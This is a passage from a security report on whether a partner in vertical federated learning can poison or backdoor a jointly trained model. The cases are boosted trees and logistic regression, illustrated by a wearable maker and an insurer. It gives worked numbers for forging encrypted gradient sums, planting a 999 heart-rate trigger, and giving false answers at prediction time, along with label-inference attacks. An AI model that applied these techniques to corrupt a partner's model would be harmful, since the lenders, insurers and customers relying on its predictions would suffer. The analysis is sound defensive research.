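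The settings $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ discourage complicated trees. Suppose there are two low-risk and two high-risk customers, and the model initially gives each a 50% chance of being high risk. The first derivative is then 0.5 for a low-risk customer and −0.5 for a high-risk one, and the second is 0.25 for everyone. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\gamma=0$, a split that separates the two classes has a value of 1. If the wearable maker scrambles its heart rates so that each side of the split gets one customer of each class, the value is 0, and the insurer will choose a different split.

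### Which attacks carry over to trees

A tree therefore tends to make little use of input from a partner that sends only noise during training, much as a trainable top model does. Gradient replacement does not work on trees either, because the wearable maker has no bottom model to train on a forged gradient and the insurer sets each leaf's score from the true labels.

The wearable maker could try to forge the sums. In many systems it can add its own numbers to encrypted ones, so it could add 3 to the first sum for the left side and subtract 3 from the first sum for the right. The worthless split would then appear to have a value of 9, and the insurer would choose it. But the insurer has every customer's derivatives and learns who went left and who went right, so it can compute the true sums and detect the forgery. Protocols that hide these lists would prevent this check.

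Poisoning the records of customers who really are low risk should still work in principle. Suppose the wearable maker knows ten low-risk customers and changes their recorded heart rates to 999. If the tree splits at 500, these ten get a leaf of their own. The score of a leaf is $-G/(H+\lambda)$, here −5/3, which corresponds to a 16% chance of being high risk. Any later applicant whose heart rate the wearable maker reports as 999 will reach the same leaf. However, the attack works only if the insurer chooses that split, and it will do so only if no other split separates the customers better.

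The wearable maker can also answer "left" instead of "right" for a new applicant, without any poisoning. Suppose an applicant's leaves in three trees have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 2.0 and an 88% chance of being high risk. If false answers in the first and third trees lead to leaves with scores of −0.8 and −0.4, the total falls to −0.6 and the chance to 35%. This can change a decision, but the attacker can only choose among existing leaves and cannot amplify its answer as it can an embedding.

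Logistic regression offers less protection because, as Pang and colleagues proved, a partner with no limit on its inputs can dominate the total. An insurer that knew the normal range of each partner's score could cap it, unless encryption hid the individual scores.

Some companies may escape attacks at prediction time because they avoid the expense of predicting jointly. *VFed-SSD* (2022) points out that making each advertising prediction jointly adds expense for encryption, networks and system design. Some researchers therefore train a second model that imitates the joint one but needs only one party's data. When the second model is in use, a partner has no embedding to falsify, but errors the partner caused in the joint model could carry over to the second.

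### Published attacks on federated trees

No one seems to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor in a vertical federated tree or poisons one to lower its accuracy. The known attacks steal data instead. Takahashi and colleagues infer which customers share a label, even when the insurer encrypts the derivatives. They cite a dozen tree systems that show every party which customers reach each point in the tree. Customers in the same leaf tend to have the same label, so the attacker links every pair that shares a leaf. In boosted trees, the attacker gives links from later trees less weight because those trees contain less information about the labels. It then finds tightly linked groups and combines them with its own features to sort the customers into clusters, one for each class.

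The attacker must know the number of classes, and it sees only the leaves created by its own splits. Takahashi and colleagues nonetheless found a significant risk for both random forests and boosted trees. The clusters are unlabeled, but an attacker that could identify the low-risk cluster would know which customers' data to poison.

*A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) describes another privacy attack, called reverse sum, in which a malicious party hides recognisable numbers in its encrypted messages to extract other parties' data. This tampering does not corrupt the predictions.

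Many designers of tree systems do not consider poisoning attacks, so the lack of poisoning experiments is weak evidence that trees are safe. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) assumes, like many works it cites, that the parties are curious but follow the protocol. *FederBoost* (2020), a system in which partners send only the order of their customers by each feature, leaves preventing poisoning to future work. The 2022 survey lists one exception, a tree system called Pivot that includes protocols for malicious parties. Such protocols can detect an incorrectly reported sum but not false input data, such as an altered heart rate.

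### No reported incidents

The surveys by Liu, Qian and Wu and their colleagues cover both applications and security, but they describe no case of a passive party poisoning a live model, and neither do the 2026 attack papers. Academic papers do not systematically record incidents, so a case may have appeared in the news or in court records without being mentioned in them.

Even a thorough search that found no attacks would be weak evidence of safety, partly because there are few systems to attack. Victims may also not notice an attack. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* argues that existing systems gave the active party no way to check whether a partner used the right data and model for a prediction. Losses from an attack can also look like chance. A lender that makes 10,000 loans with a 2% default rate expects about 200 defaults, and chance alone typically moves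 this number by about 14, so ten more defaults from a backdoor would not stand out. WeBank's halved defaults are a reason to doubt that anyone had badly damaged its model, but they do not rule out a backdoor for a few borrowers.

A company that discovered an attack might keep quiet to protect its reputation or settle privately with its partner. If each incident had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of ten became public. There may also have been no attacks. The partners in these systems are identifiable companies with contracts, and one that is paid for each prediction has a reason not to risk losing its customer.

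### What a real partner knows

A backdoor with a chosen label requires some knowledge of what the labels mean, and two 2026 papers disagree about whether a passive party would have it. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on triggerless attacks, write that the parties collaborate on training objectives and "typically share a small amount of training data examples", and that an attacker could also buy labelled data or find some publicly. Zhao and colleagues object to this kind of assumption because the active party has no duty to reveal the task or even the number of classes. They conclude that no existing attack is feasible without such knowledge. Neither paper cites a contract or a deployed system for its claim, and a company with no duty to explain its task may still do so in practice.

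The WeBank case supports Liu and colleagues on the purpose of the model. DigFin reports that the model's use is "strictly restricted" to the credit risk of small businesses. A restriction like this is of little use to an invoice centre that doesn't know about it, so the centre probably knew what the model was for. It could also guess that the labels recorded who repaid. The article does not mention any sharing of labelled examples, but the centre might not need them. If a company suddenly stopped issuing invoices, the centre could suspect that the company had failed and would default.

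An advertising partner may see some of the labels. When a platform trains a model to predict clicks, the advertiser can often tell which users clicked because they arrive at its website. The wearable maker has no similar way to see the insurer's risk bands.

The contracts are not public, but the law gives some indication of what they must cover. According to slides on the documentation site of FATE, an open-source platform that began at WeBank, contracts for data transactions with third parties must meet legal data-protection obligations. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, so a clinic would find it hard to justify processing patients' records for a task that nobody had explained. However, the clinic could learn the purpose without learning the classes or seeing any labels.

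Platform documentation mainly describes the messages the parties exchange, so it does not settle whether a partner is likely to know the number of classes. If a fixed top model adds the embeddings, each embedding has one number per class, so every partner knows how many classes there are. Zhao and colleagues claim that a partner is unlikely to know this, but they also write that the parties agree on model architectures before training. Their claim is more plausible for a trainable top model, which accepts embeddings of any agreed length.

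Zhao and colleagues are right that researchers should not assume that attackers have labelled examples, but their strictest threat model does not fit the WeBank case well. That model also covers only attackers who want a particular label predicted. The non-targeted attacks need no knowledge of the task, so the wearable maker could lower the model's accuracy even if the insurer kept its task completely secret.
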